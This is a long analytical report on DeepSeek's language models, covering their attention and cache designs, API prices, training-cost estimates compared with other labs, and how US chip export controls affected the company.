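DeepSeek introduced multi-head latent attention in V2, released in May 2024, and kept it in V3. The chips store one short list of numbers per token in each layer, from which they can recover the keys and values of every head. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* gives the steps, which start from the token's internal representation, h, a list of 7,168 numbers in V3.

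1. The layer compresses h into a latent vector of 512 numbers: c = W₁h.
2. It can expand c into keys and values for all 128 heads: k = W₂c and v = W₃c. Each head gets 128 numbers of each.
3. It makes a separate key of 64 numbers that carries the token's position: p = RoPE(W₄h). RoPE rotates the numbers by an angle that depends on the position. All heads share p.
4. Each head joins its own key to p, giving 192 numbers, and scores the match with a later token's query q as q · [k; p] / √192. It converts the scores into weights that add up to 1 and averages the values.

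The model learns the matrices W₁ to W₄ during training. The cache stores only c and p, which total 576 numbers per layer. Full keys and values for 128 heads would take 2 × 128 × 128 = 32,768 numbers, or 57 times as many.

The chips can skip rebuilding the keys. Because q · (W₂c) equals (W₂ᵀq) · c, they can transform the query once and compare it directly with the stored vectors. DeepSeek keeps the positional key separate because if RoPE rotated the rebuilt keys, the query would need a different transformation for every earlier position. With this shortcut, each head handles 576 numbers for the comparison and 512 for the average, instead of 192 and 128. That is 3.4 times as much calculation, but it is worthwhile when the chips spend most of their time waiting for memory.

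V3 stores 576 numbers per token in each of its 61 layers, at 2 bytes per number, so its cache takes 576 × 61 × 2 = 70,272 bytes per token. Llama 3.1 405B and Qwen2.5 72B already used a simpler way to save memory, grouped-query attention, in which several heads share the same keys and values. Both models store eight sets of keys and values per layer. The last column shows the cache memory for a conversation of 128,000 tokens, which is about the length of a novel and the most that V3 accepts.

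| Model | Numbers per layer | Layers | Cache per token | Cache for 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 576 | 61 | 70 KB | 9.0 GB |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 2,048 | 80 | 328 KB | 41.9 GB |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2,048 | 126 | 516 KB | 66.1 GB |

An H800 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a single conversation of this length with Llama would nearly fill one. Llama's cache is about seven times as large as V3's. Latent attention accounts for a factor of 3.6, and the remaining factor of two comes from Llama having twice as many layers. The fair measure of DeepSeek's invention is therefore the 3.6-fold reduction compared with the method its rivals used, rather than the 57-fold reduction compared with full attention. DeepSeek reports that latent attention performs about as well as full attention.

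*The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026) calculates the conversation length at which reading the cache takes more time than reading the parameters. We can estimate this length roughly for a batch of 100 conversations by comparing the sizes of the cache and the parameters. Llama's parameters take up 810 gigabytes in 16-bit numbers, and its cache exceeds that size once the conversations average about 16,000 tokens. V3's parameters take up 671 gigabytes in 8-bit numbers, but its cache doesn't exceed that size until the average reaches about 95,000 tokens.

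A small cache also helps DeepSeek run its mixture of experts. Each routed expert receives on average only one thirty-second of the batch, so batches have to be large for the experts to run efficiently. DeepSeek's standard setup for generating text with V3 is a group of 320 chips, with batches of up to about 256 tokens per expert. To reach 256, the group has to serve roughly 8,200 conversations at once. If these average 10,000 tokens, V3's cache takes up at least 5.8 of the group's 25.6 terabytes of memory. With a cache as large as Llama's, the same conversations would need 42 terabytes, so DeepSeek would have to use smaller, less efficient batches.

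### Sparse attention in V3.2

Latent attention shrinks the cache, but the model still compares each token with every earlier one. When V3 reads an input, this takes about 5 million operations per earlier token, while the rest of the computation for each token takes about 74 billion. Attention therefore makes up more than half of the arithmetic for any token with more than about 15,000 tokens before it. For the last token of a 128,000-token input, attention takes nearly nine times as many operations as everything else.

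DeepSeek addressed this in V3.2, which it released experimentally in September 2025 and in final form that December. As *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes, a small component called the lightning indexer scores each earlier token s for the current token t:

I(t, s) = Σⱼ wⱼ × max(0, qⱼ · kₛ).

Here kₛ is a short key for the earlier token, and the qⱼ are a few short queries for the current one, with weights wⱼ. The main attention then uses only the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores, so its work on an input of L tokens grows with L × 2,048 instead of L². At the end of a 128,000-token input, it handles about one-sixtieth as many tokens as it would if it used all of them.

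The indexer itself still scores every pair of tokens. It uses little compute because it has few heads and uses 8-bit numbers, but each layer runs its own indexer. *IndexCache* (2026) points out that at long context lengths, the indexers together account for a significant part of the compute used for attention.

DeepSeek added sparse attention to its existing V3.1-Terminus model. It first trained only the indexer, on 2.1 billion tokens, to predict where full attention put its weight. It then trained the whole model with sparse attention switched on for another 944 billion tokens, about 6 per cent of the number used to pretrain V3. A lab can therefore adopt the technique without training a new model from scratch.

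Sparse attention doesn't seem to have made the model's answers worse. DeepSeek found no substantial loss on its benchmarks, and the versions with and without sparse attention got closely matched ratings on ChatbotArena, a site where users compare models' answers. On AA-LCR, an outside test of reasoning over long documents, the sparse version scored four points higher. According to its news page (DeepSeek (2026)), when DeepSeek released the experimental version, it cut prices by more than half for its API, the interface through which other companies' software sends requests to a model.

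Selection alone does not make the cache smaller. The chips have to keep every earlier token in the cache, because any of them might be among the 2,048 that a later token uses.

### Compressing the cache in V4

DeepSeek released a preview of V4 in April 2026. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active, and V4-Flash has 284 billion, of which 13 billion are active. Both accept a million tokens. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two kinds of attention layer, which alternate through most of the network:

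- Compressed sparse attention merges the cache of every 4 tokens into one entry, then uses an indexer to select entries. V4-Pro selects 1,024, according to *DeepSeek V4*, a third-party summary of the model's published settings.
- Heavily compressed attention merges every 128 tokens into one entry and uses all the entries.

Each entry is a weighted average, and the model calculates the weights from the text. In a million-token conversation, the first kind of layer selects from 250,000 entries, while the second kind has only about 7,800, so it reads them all. Merging loses detail, and a token cannot use the merged entry for its own block because that block is still incomplete, so every layer also keeps a short window of recent tokens unmerged.

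DeepSeek estimates that with a context of one million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27 per cent as much computation per token as V3.2 and 10 per cent as much cache. For V4-Flash, it estimates 10 per cent of the computation and 7 per cent of the cache. The savings are much smaller in short conversations, where attention is a minor part of the work. V4-Pro probably needs more computation than V3.2 in these conversations, because it has about a third more active parameters.

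### V4.1-Flash and the cost of agents

V4.1-Flash, from September 2026, is aimed at agents, which use tools to carry out a task in many steps. An agent may read a whole code repository to write a few lines, and it usually sends its entire history back to the model at each step. Reading input therefore accounts for much of the cost.

In a standard transformer, each layer computes its keys and values from its own input, so the model has to run every layer on everything it reads. V4.1-Flash has 40 layers, and the upper 20 compute their long-range keys and values from the output of the 20th, so the model can stop after the 20th layer for nearly all of the input. It uses 8 billion parameters per token when it reads and 16 billion when it writes. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) says the idea came from YOCO, a design other researchers published in 2024.

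DeepSeek also let groups of layers share one cache and reduced most of the stored numbers from 8 bits to 4. The cache fell to 890 bytes per token, about a quarter of V4-Flash's. It takes an eighth of the space on disk, where DeepSeek keeps the caches of paused conversations. DeepSeek no longer stores the windows of recent tokens on disk, but recalculates them approximately when a conversation resumes. It reports that this causes a negligible loss of quality.

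The following figures leave out the windows, which hardly matter at this length. The report gives the last figure directly, and the three above it follow from DeepSeek's rounded ratios. V3 could not handle a million tokens.

| Model | Cache per token | Cache for one million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| V3 (December 2024) | 70 KB | 70 GB |
| V3.2 (December 2025) | about 50 KB | about 50 GB |
| V4-Pro (April 2026) | about 5 KB | about 5 GB |
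| V4-Flash (April 2026) | about 3.6 KB | about 3.6 GB |
| V4.1-Flash (September 2026) | 0.89 KB | 0.89 GB |

V4.1-Flash is nearly twice the size of V4-Flash, with 552 billion parameters and another 196 billion in lookup tables. The larger size is practical for a busy service because all its users share the parameters, while each conversation needs its own cache.

### What customers pay for a task

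In early August 2026, Artificial Analysis, a San Francisco firm that tests AI models, estimated that customers paid an average of 3 cents per task for V4-Flash, 86 cents for Kimi K3 from the Chinese lab Moonshot AI, $1.86 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and $3.15 for Claude Fable 5 from the American lab Anthropic. The tasks came from the firm's Intelligence Index, which combines nine benchmarks of programming, reasoning and office work, according to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek's new AI model is by far the cheapest of well-known models* (2026). The estimate includes both the price per token and the number of tokens each model reads and writes, because a model with a low price per token can still be expensive if it needs many more tokens.

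The 105-fold price gap between V4-Flash and Claude Fable 5 is between models of different ability. V4-Flash scored 50 out of 100 on the index, Kimi K3 scored 57, and Claude Fable 5 scored at least 59. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, is a closer match to V4-Flash, with a score of 51. *DeepSeek V4 Flash低价斩杀线背后*, published by TMTPost (钛媒体), reports that GLM-5.2 cost $4.29 per million output tokens and V4-Flash cost $0.28, a 15-fold gap. This is still a comparison of prices, which include each company's profit margin and reflect how it chooses to run its service.

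### How slow service lowers the price

Because R1 is an open-weight model, other companies can sell access to it, and their prices depend heavily on the service they offer. Zhou and colleagues, who compared these companies in May 2025, argue that a provider can reach almost any price per token by adjusting how long users wait for the first token, how fast the rest arrive, and how much text the model can take into account.

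To lower its costs, DeepSeek made users wait many seconds for an answer to begin, generated text at about 25 tokens per second, and limited the context to 64,000 tokens, half of what V3 can handle. Microsoft charged 2.5 times as much for the same model but started answering 25 seconds sooner. Some smaller companies matched DeepSeek's price with a shorter wait, or with more than 2.5 times the context. By then, DeepSeek no longer had the lowest price for the speed it offered.

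The low speed came mainly from very large batches, which make each token cheaper but each user's answer slower. Zhou and colleagues think DeepSeek did this deliberately, to serve the public with as few chips as possible and keep the rest for research. The cluster's network also limits speed. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* calculates that sending tokens to their experts and back takes at least 14.8 milliseconds for each token written, which caps the speed at 67 tokens per second, however fast the chips calculate. Nvidia's GB200 system has much faster links, which would raise the theoretical cap to about 1,200 tokens per second.

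Part of R1's price advantage in early 2025 therefore came from worse service. But companies with faster service could still sell R1 for $2 to $4 per million tokens (averaged over three input tokens for each output token), so the model itself was cheap to run.

### The price rise of August 2026

The 3-cent estimate soon went out of date. On 13 August 2026, DeepSeek announced that it would raise its prices from 17 August and charge half as much outside peak hours. Rai (2026), in *DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times*, reported a rise from $0.28 to $1.32 per million tokens at peak. Zhang Yaqi (张雅琦), in *DeepSeek宣布API涨价*, gives the full list in yuan. V4-Pro's prices rose too, and its peak price for cached input became 12 times as high.

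V4.1-Flash replaced V4-Flash on 10 September, at lower prices. The table shows prices in dollars per million tokens, some converted from yuan. Cached input is text that the model already processed in an earlier request, so DeepSeek can load its cache from disk instead of processing the text again.

| | Cached input | New input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| V4-Flash, before 17 August | 0.003 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
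| V4-Flash, from 17 August, peak | 0.015 | 0.44 | 1.32 |
| V4.1-Flash, from 10 September, peak | 0.006 | 0.30 | 1.20 |

In August, V4-Flash's peak price rose to between three and five times its earlier level, depending on the kind of token, although the model's design had not changed. The same task would then cost 9 to 15 cents at peak and about half that off-peak. If Claude Fable 5's price stayed the same, the gap between the two models shrank from 105-fold to between 21-fold and 35-fold at peak.

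DeepSeek said the peak pricing was meant to allocate resources more sensibly, according to Liu Xiaojie (刘晓洁, 2026) in *DeepSeek不再白菜价*. TMTPost attributes the price rise largely to overload. After the final version of V4-Flash came out on 31 July, customers used 7.1 trillion tokens of it in one week through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many AI companies. TMTPost also mentions the cost of DeepSeek's planned data centres.

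The earlier prices do not seem to have been below cost. Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻), citing unnamed sources, reports in *机构Artificial Analysis：DeepSeek V4-Flash运行成本全球最低* that DeepSeek has a gross margin above 50 per cent on annual API revenue of $400 million to $500 million. DeepSeek's founder, Liang, has said that API income repays the price of a batch of servers in about ten months. Both claims come from the company or people close to it, and DeepSeek was reportedly preparing to go public, which gave it a reason to look profitable.

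The September prices fit the changes in the model's design quite well. Compared with V4-Flash at the August rates, cached input cost 60 per cent less, new input about a third less and output only 9 per cent less. The cache had shrunk to a quarter of its former size or less. The number of parameters active when the model reads had fallen from 13 billion to 8 billion, while the number active when it writes had risen to 16 billion. Franzen (2026), in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate*, notes that an agent may reread far more cached text than it takes in new text, so the largest price cut is where agents benefit most. Yet output at peak times cost four times as much as it had in early August.

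Other hosts' prices are a better guide to the running cost than DeepSeek's own. *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash API Pricing & Speed* (2026), from the price tracker ModelIndex, listed 31 companies selling V4.1-Flash on 8 October. One of them, Morph, charged about 2 cents per million tokens of new input and 42 cents for output, well below DeepSeek's off-peak prices of 15 and 60 cents, and delivered 52 tokens per second. Some hosts may be selling at a loss to win customers. But they did not develop the model and have no research to fund from its sales, so their prices are probably closer to what it costs to run.

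## What did DeepSeek's models cost to develop?

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* puts the cost of training V3 at $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million H800 chip-hours at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. Pretraining took 2.664 million of those hours, training it to handle long inputs took 119,000, and the final stages that turned it into an assistant took 5,000.

DeepSeek mostly runs its own data centres, so it did not pay this rent. But a rental price is a reasonable way to value the use of chips a company already owns, because it covers a share of the chip's purchase price, the electricity, the building and the owner's profit. Researchers at Epoch AI assume $1.50 to $3.00 an hour for the same chip. At those prices, V3 would have cost between $4.2 million and $8.4 million.

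In the same passage, DeepSeek says the total leaves out earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. The company therefore never claimed to have developed V3 for under $6 million, although many people read the figure that way in January 2025.

### Testing the V3 figure

The chip-hours reported for V3 are consistent with the amount of arithmetic its training required. They imply that each H800 chip performed about 340 trillion operations per second, or 35 per cent of its maximum with 16-bit numbers. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), an Epoch AI study, assumes 15 to 35 per cent for pretraining on H800s. V3 is at the top of that range, which is plausible because it did much of its arithmetic with faster 8-bit numbers.

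Meta's figures for Llama 3.1 405B give almost the same speed. Meta used 30.84 million H100 hours, according to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), and 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 342 trillion operations per second per chip. DeepSeek's hours therefore don't imply a speed so far above other labs' that they would look suspicious.

*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) checks DeepSeek's figures without relying on its count of training tokens. It uses the rule of thumb that a model should train on about 20 tokens per parameter. For V3's 671 billion parameters, this gives 13.4 trillion tokens, 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and about 2.5 million chip-hours, all close to what DeepSeek reported. The agreement is partly luck, because the rule comes from dense models and would give only 0.74 trillion tokens if applied to the 37 billion parameters that V3 uses for each token.

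Anyone can download V3, count its parameters and see how many each token uses, but nobody outside DeepSeek can count the training tokens or inspect the records of chip use. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made the same distinction between model size and training tokens in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, though he accepted DeepSeek's number at face value.

A false token count could not change the cost estimate much. Each trillion tokens took 180,000 chip-hours, or $0.36 million at DeepSeek's price. If the company had trained V3 on 33 trillion tokens, the number that The Decoder reports for V4-Pro in 2026, pretraining would have cost about $12 million. Reaching $100 million would take nearly 280 trillion tokens, about 18 times as many as Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B.

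DeepSeek could also have left a failed attempt at the run out of the hours it reported. It says that training had no unrecoverable failures and never had to go back to an earlier saved version of the model, so the hours should include no repeated work, but readers have to trust DeepSeek's account.

### What R1 added

DeepSeek's first paper on R1, in January 2025, gave no training cost. In the SemiAnalysis report *DeepSeek Debates*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) thought DeepSeek left it out deliberately, because the true amount of compute would show that the company had more chips than people believed. Epoch AI estimated the cost at about $1 million and thought this estimate was equally likely to be too high or too low.

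In September 2025 *Nature* published a revised version of *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, with a table of costs in its supplement. Training R1-Zero took 512 H800s about 198 hours, and training R1 took the same chips about 80 hours. DeepSeek used another 5,000 chip-hours to create training examples. At $2 per chip-hour, the three items cost $202,000, $82,000 and $10,000, for a total of $294,000, about 5 per cent of the cost of V3.

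These hours are also plausible. R1-Zero generated about 5.3 million answers during training, or 53 per chip-hour. If the answers averaged 4,000 tokens, as Epoch AI assumed, each chip had to generate about 60 tokens per second. A chip would generate about 640 tokens per second with the batch sizes in DeepSeek's standard setup for V3 and the 25 tokens per second that each user of its public service received. DeepSeek therefore had enough time for much longer answers and for the calculations that update the model.

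CTV News reported in a headline that DeepSeek's "hit AI model" had cost just $294,000 to train. That amount covers only the steps from V3 to R1. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, it is in addition to the roughly $6 million spent on V3. Before rounding, V3 cost about $5.6 million, so the two together cost about $5.9 million.

The $294,000 also omits preparatory work. DeepSeek first tried its methods on a model with 30 billion parameters, using older A100 chips, and it describes several approaches that failed, but the cost table includes none of this. V3's total has a similar gap. The 5,000 chip-hours listed for its final stages are far too few to include training the internal version of R1 that generated some of the training examples used in those stages.

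### The cost of experiments

DeepSeek has not published what it spent on research before V3's final run, but the V3 report describes some of that research. The company tested load balancing, multi-token prediction and 8-bit training, each on a pair of models with about 230 billion parameters, trained on 540 billion to 900 billion tokens. If all six models were trained separately and used about 21 billion parameters per token, like DeepSeek's similarly sized V2, they took about 5 × 10²³ FLOP, or 15 per cent of V3's pretraining compute. At V3's cost per operation, that would have cost about $0.8 million for three design questions, and DeepSeek must have investigated many others. Multi-head latent attention alone took a team several months, according to Patel and colleagues.

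Other labs' accounts give a better idea of the total cost of development. Denain and Wu compared what three companies spent on compute for research and development with the estimated cost of the final training runs behind their released models. The rest went on experiments, unreleased models and generating training data. The last column is calculated from the other figures.

| Company | Period of spending | Research and development compute | Share for final runs | Cost of final runs |
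|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | about $480 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | about $27 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | about $32 million |

The totals for the two Chinese companies come from documents they published before listing on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Z.ai's total mainly covers compute it rented from others, so the true share for final runs may be lower. MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which may have cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Leaving that model out of the final runs lowers the share to about 12 per cent.

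OpenAI's total of $5 billion is less certain, because Epoch AI based it on press reports of documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, which included projections for the rest of the year. The documents listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, but the research figure was one year's portion of a cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed the cost was spread over two years, so it counted $2 billion for research.

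If DeepSeek divided its compute in a similar way, the $5.9 million for V3 and R1 would correspond to $26 million to $61 million of research and development compute. This estimate is rough because a company's total includes work on other models, including future ones. DeepSeek may also have needed fewer experiments than a leading lab, since a follower can learn from others what works. Denain and Wu looked for this pattern and found that MiniMax fits it but Z.ai does not, though three companies are too few to draw a conclusion.

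### SemiAnalysis's estimates

At the end of January 2025, Patel and colleagues estimated that DeepSeek's servers had cost about $1.6 billion and put the cost of operating them at $944 million. They said the $6 million figure was wrong as a measure of what the model cost.

Patel and colleagues based their estimates on their belief that DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, a generation that includes the H100, the H800 and the weaker H20. They refer readers to SemiAnalysis's own model of the chip market for details. Their server estimate works out at $32,000 per chip. Amodei, using the same reported number of chips, put the cost of the chips at about $1 billion, or $20,000 each. A complete server costs more than its AI chips, which could account for the difference.

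The number of chips is the weakest part of this calculation, because both cost estimates depend on it and DeepSeek has not confirmed it. Even if the number is right, the estimates do not give the cost of V3. Patel and colleagues say that DeepSeek shares the chips with High-Flyer, and that the two use them for trading, research and serving customers as well as training. The servers also remain useful for years. In one year, 50,000 chips provide 438 million chip-hours, and V3's training used 0.6 per cent of that.

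The $944 million operating estimate must cover several years, because over a single year it would come to about $2.15 per chip-hour. That is more than the rent of an H800, which also has to cover the chip itself. If the servers last four years and the operating estimate covers the same period, servers and operation together cost $1.45 per chip-hour, and V3's 2.788 million hours would cost about $4 million. SemiAnalysis's estimate of billions is therefore compatible with DeepSeek's $5.576 million, since the first figure is for a fleet of chips and the second is for a small part of that fleet's use.

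On the same four-year assumption, DeepSeek and High-Flyer would have spent about $640 million a year on computing. The final training runs for V3 and R1 would make up less than 1 per cent of one year's spending, a far smaller share than at the three companies in Denain and Wu's study. The share may be this small because trading and customer service used many of the chips, or because many arrived too late to help with V3. The estimate of 50,000 chips may also be too high.

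### Six ways to count the cost

The published figures answer different questions, depending on which costs they include.

| Cost | Amount | Period | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| V3's final training run | $5.576 million | about 57 days | DeepSeek's chip-hours at $2 each |
| R1's additional training | $0.294 million | about 12 days of training | DeepSeek's chip-hours at $2 each |
| Experiments and failed runs | no published figure; perhaps $20 million to $55 million | unknown | shares at other labs from Denain and Wu |
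| Staff | no published total; about 150 people | January 2025 | Patel and colleagues |
| Servers owned | about $1.6 billion | purchases over several years | Patel and colleagues |
| Operation of the servers | $944 million | several years | Patel and colleagues |

Adding up the rows would count some costs twice, because the $2 rent in the first two rows already covers part of the cost of the servers and of running them.

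Staff costs are hard to estimate. Patel and colleagues mention alleged offers of more than $1.3 million to promising candidates. If all 150 employees earned $1.3 million a year, the payroll would be $195 million. The real total is probably much lower, but even a tenth of $195 million would be more than three times the cost of V3's final run.

### Comparing like with like

In early 2025 many people compared DeepSeek's $6 million with the billions that American labs spend. OpenAI spent $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, nearly 900 times V3's $5.576 million, but that covered a year of experiments and every model OpenAI was working on. People who replied that DeepSeek "really" spent $1.6 billion made the same mistake in reverse. They compared the purchase price of a fleet of servers with the cost of using 2,048 chips for two months, which makes DeepSeek appear to have understated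 its costs almost 300-fold.

V3's $5.576 million is fairly compared with the cost of other models' final training runs. Amodei says that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released by Anthropic in June 2024, cost "a few $10M's" to train. He describes it as a mid-sized model and denies a rumour that a larger, more expensive model was used to train it. If "a few" means two to five, Sonnet cost about 4 to 9 times as much as V3. Amodei did not give an exact figure, and he had an interest in making the gap look small because he runs a competitor of DeepSeek and was arguing for stricter export controls.

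Independent figures suggest that other American models of the time cost a similar amount. Epoch AI put the training compute of OpenAI's GPT-4o at 1 × 10²⁵ to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At V3's speed per chip and $2 per chip-hour, that would cost $16 million to $81 million, or 3 to 15 times as much as V3. CTV News reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2023 that training foundation models cost well over $100 million. His figure is harder to use because it concerns an earlier generation of models and may include more than the final run.

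Some developers have published their chip-hours, so their models' costs can be compared at a single price per chip-hour. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, gives the figures for the last two models. Swiss public institutions developed Apertus, and gpt-oss is an open-weight model from OpenAI.

| Model | Release | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 30.84 million (H100) | $62 million |
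| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 2.79 million (H800) | $5.6 million |
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | 2.1 million (H100) | $4.2 million |
| Apertus-70B | September 2025 | about 6 million (H200) | $12 million |

DeepSeek's V3 used one-eleventh as many chip-hours as Llama. OpenAI later used even fewer for gpt-oss, a smaller mixture-of-experts model with about 5 billion active parameters. So a rich lab can also do a final training run for a few million dollars when it wants a small model, and readers can't infer the cost of that run from the lab's total spending.

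Comparing whole companies also gives a gap of about tenfold. OpenAI spent about $6.8 billion on compute in 2024, including $1.8 billion for inference, while SemiAnalysis's estimates imply about $640 million a year for DeepSeek and High-Flyer together. Amodei argued that DeepSeek had perhaps a third to a half as many chips as American labs, so its total spending was "not vastly different" from theirs. That seems to understate a tenfold gap with OpenAI, though the gap is nowhere near 900-fold.

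### Costs of later models

A headline cost can be misleading because it may cover only a small part of a company's development spending. MiniMax, for example, reported that the reinforcement learning for its M1 model took three weeks on 512 H800s and cost $0.53 million, nearly twice the total for R1. The M1 figure excludes pretraining, and it is less than 0.4 per cent of the $141 million that, according to Denain and Wu, MiniMax spent on research and development compute in the year to September 2025.

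Baidu has disclosed less about ERNIE 4.5. *Buy versus Build an LLM* lists 2,016 H800 GPUs for the model but no training time, so we cannot calculate a training cost.

For DeepSeek's V4, the published sizes and token counts allow a rough estimate. V4-Pro has 49 billion active parameters and trained on 33 trillion tokens, which gives

6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP,

or about three times the figure for V3. At V3's speed and price, pretraining would cost about $16 million. V4-Flash, with 13 billion active parameters and 32 trillion tokens, would cost about $4 million. The true amounts may differ, since DeepSeek may have used other chips or reached a different speed, and the estimates leave out all training after pretraining.

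Li (2026), in *China's AI models are closing the gap with overseas rivals*, reports an estimate by the investment bank UBS that leading Chinese models cost roughly one-tenth as much to train as comparable foreign ones. This is close to the gap between V3 and Llama. But Li does not say which costs UBS included or which models it compared, so the estimate adds little to developers' figures.

A leaked transcript gives some idea of DeepSeek's total costs in 2026. Huxiu's *梁文锋投资者交流会* (2026) reproduces the transcript, supposedly of a meeting in May between Liang and investors. In it, Liang says that annual revenue of $1 billion would cover research and all other expenses. Huxiu warns that neither Liang nor DeepSeek has confirmed the transcript, and that its numbers may be wrong because speech-recognition software produced it. However, *DeepSeek pauses fundraising after founder's leaked comments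 go viral* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that DeepSeek suspended a funding round after posts about Liang's remarks spread online. The suspension suggests that at least some of the remarks were genuine.

If DeepSeek's annual costs are roughly $1 billion, they are more than 60 times the estimated cost of pretraining V4-Pro but far below those of the leading American labs. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget.

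DeepSeek is now trying to spend more. In October 2026 it was reportedly seeking up to 100 billion yuan ($15 billion) from investors for model training, computing infrastructure and staff (Global Times, *DeepSeek plans to raise $15b in new funding round*, 2026). Yet *China's AI financing gap* (Stan, 2026) quotes Liang as saying, "We simply can't afford to train the largest models." The final training run of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 cost about $390 million, based on the middle of Epoch AI's ranges for the number of chips, their rental price and the training time. That is 25 times the estimate for V4-Pro, excluding the experiments that led up to GPT-4.5's final run.

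## How constrained was DeepSeek, and did scarcity cause its gains?

Many commentators credited V3 and R1 to the export controls. They argued that because DeepSeek could not buy enough good chips, its engineers had to find savings that American labs, with chips to spare, had no reason to look for. If they are right, the richer labs probably did overlook gains, since a saving is worth more to a lab with a larger training bill. This explanation needs evidence both that DeepSeek was short of chips while it developed its methods and, separately, that the shortage led it to them.

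### Which chips the rules allowed

The first US controls, in October 2022, stopped Nvidia from selling its A100 and H100 chips in China, so Nvidia introduced the H800, which stayed within the limits. Policy researchers Lennart Heim and Huang wrote in the newsletter ChinaTalk in January 2025 that the H800 performs about as well as the H100 for DeepSeek's kind of work. They therefore date the first real restriction to October 2023, when the US banned the H800 too. That left the H20, which is slower at training but well suited to inference.

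| Date | US rule | Effect on Chinese labs |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | First controls on advanced AI chips | They lose the A100 and H100 but can buy the H800 |
| October 2023 | Stricter limits | They lose the H800 but can buy the H20 |
| November 2023 | Licences for companies with headquarters in China, wherever they operate | Their foreign branches need licences too |
| 2025 | Licences for the H20 | They can no longer count on buying the H20 |
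| January 2026 | Case-by-case review for chips such as the H200 | They may get better chips, under strict conditions |
| November 2026 | Licences for data centres that rent large amounts of compute to Chinese companies | They may lose rented clusters abroad |

The rules did not tighten steadily. Until January 2026, US officials normally refused applications to export chips such as the H200, a successor to the H100. They now consider applications that meet certain conditions, including tests by an outside laboratory and checks on who uses the chips remotely, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. In May 2026, officials had to remind exporters that the November 2023 requirement still applied, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*.

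### What DeepSeek had

DeepSeek's best-documented chips are the ones it has disclosed: 2,048 H800s for V3, 512 H800s for R1, and an unstated number of A100s for early experiments on R1. DeepSeek trained V3 about a year after the US banned the H800, but the chips were legal if it bought them before the ban. Heim and Huang say DeepSeek also operated Asia's first cluster of 10,000 A100s.

The A100 cluster alone could have done the arithmetic for V3's final training run. An A100 can do about 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, a little under a third of the H800's maximum, so 10,000 of them have about one and a half times the capacity of the 2,048 H800s that trained V3. At 15 to 35 per cent of their maximum, the range Epoch AI assumes for pretraining on H800s, they would have done the run's 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations in 5 to 12 weeks, leaving aside any problems with memory or networking. DeepSeek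 took just under eight weeks. The run therefore needed no more chips than the company is said to have had before the controls, although High-Flyer may have been using some of them for trading.

The larger estimate of 50,000 Hopper chips is much less certain. Amodei, citing SemiAnalysis, describes a mix of H100s, H800s and H20s, while Heim and Huang mention a reported cluster of 50,000 H800s. These are very different holdings, because the H20 is much weaker for training. DeepSeek has confirmed neither version.

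Amodei also inferred that DeepSeek had some smuggled chips. The US had never allowed sales of the H100 to China, so any H100s DeepSeek had must have arrived illegally. He thought the H800s had probably shipped before the ban, and the H20 was still legal when he wrote. His inference depends on SemiAnalysis being right about the H100s. Nvidia said DeepSeek's advances were "fully export control compliant", but as the maker of the chips, it had an interest in saying so.

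Moonshot AI faced similar allegations in 2026. Stan's *White House: Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) reports that in July a White House official said the company had used banned Nvidia chips to build Kimi K3, and that Nvidia's chief executive disagreed. In November Bloomberg described financing documents for a deal in which Moonshot would rent 32 servers in western China containing Nvidia's B300, a far more powerful chip that the US does not allow into China without a licence. Moonshot disputes the documents and says it has no business relationship with the servers' owner.

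The price in those documents suggests how scarce such chips had become. Stan (2026), in *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*, reports that the deal was worth $64.8 million, or about $2 million per server. Bloomberg estimated that this was roughly 350 per cent above the going rate in the US. SemiAnalysis estimates that smugglers have brought hundreds of thousands of banned chips into China. If both figures are right, Chinese labs could get restricted chips in 2026 but paid several times the normal price. We can't infer from either figure what chips DeepSeek had in 2023 and 2024, when it developed V3.

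### The argument from scarcity

*DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025), a commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, appeared nine days after R1. It argues that a company with plenty of computing power feels little pressure to use it efficiently. Chinese engineers could not reach the top by adding more chips, so they worked on training methods instead. The commentary concludes that the controls may be accelerating China's progress in AI, and it predicts that other Chinese companies will develop efficient methods for the same reason.

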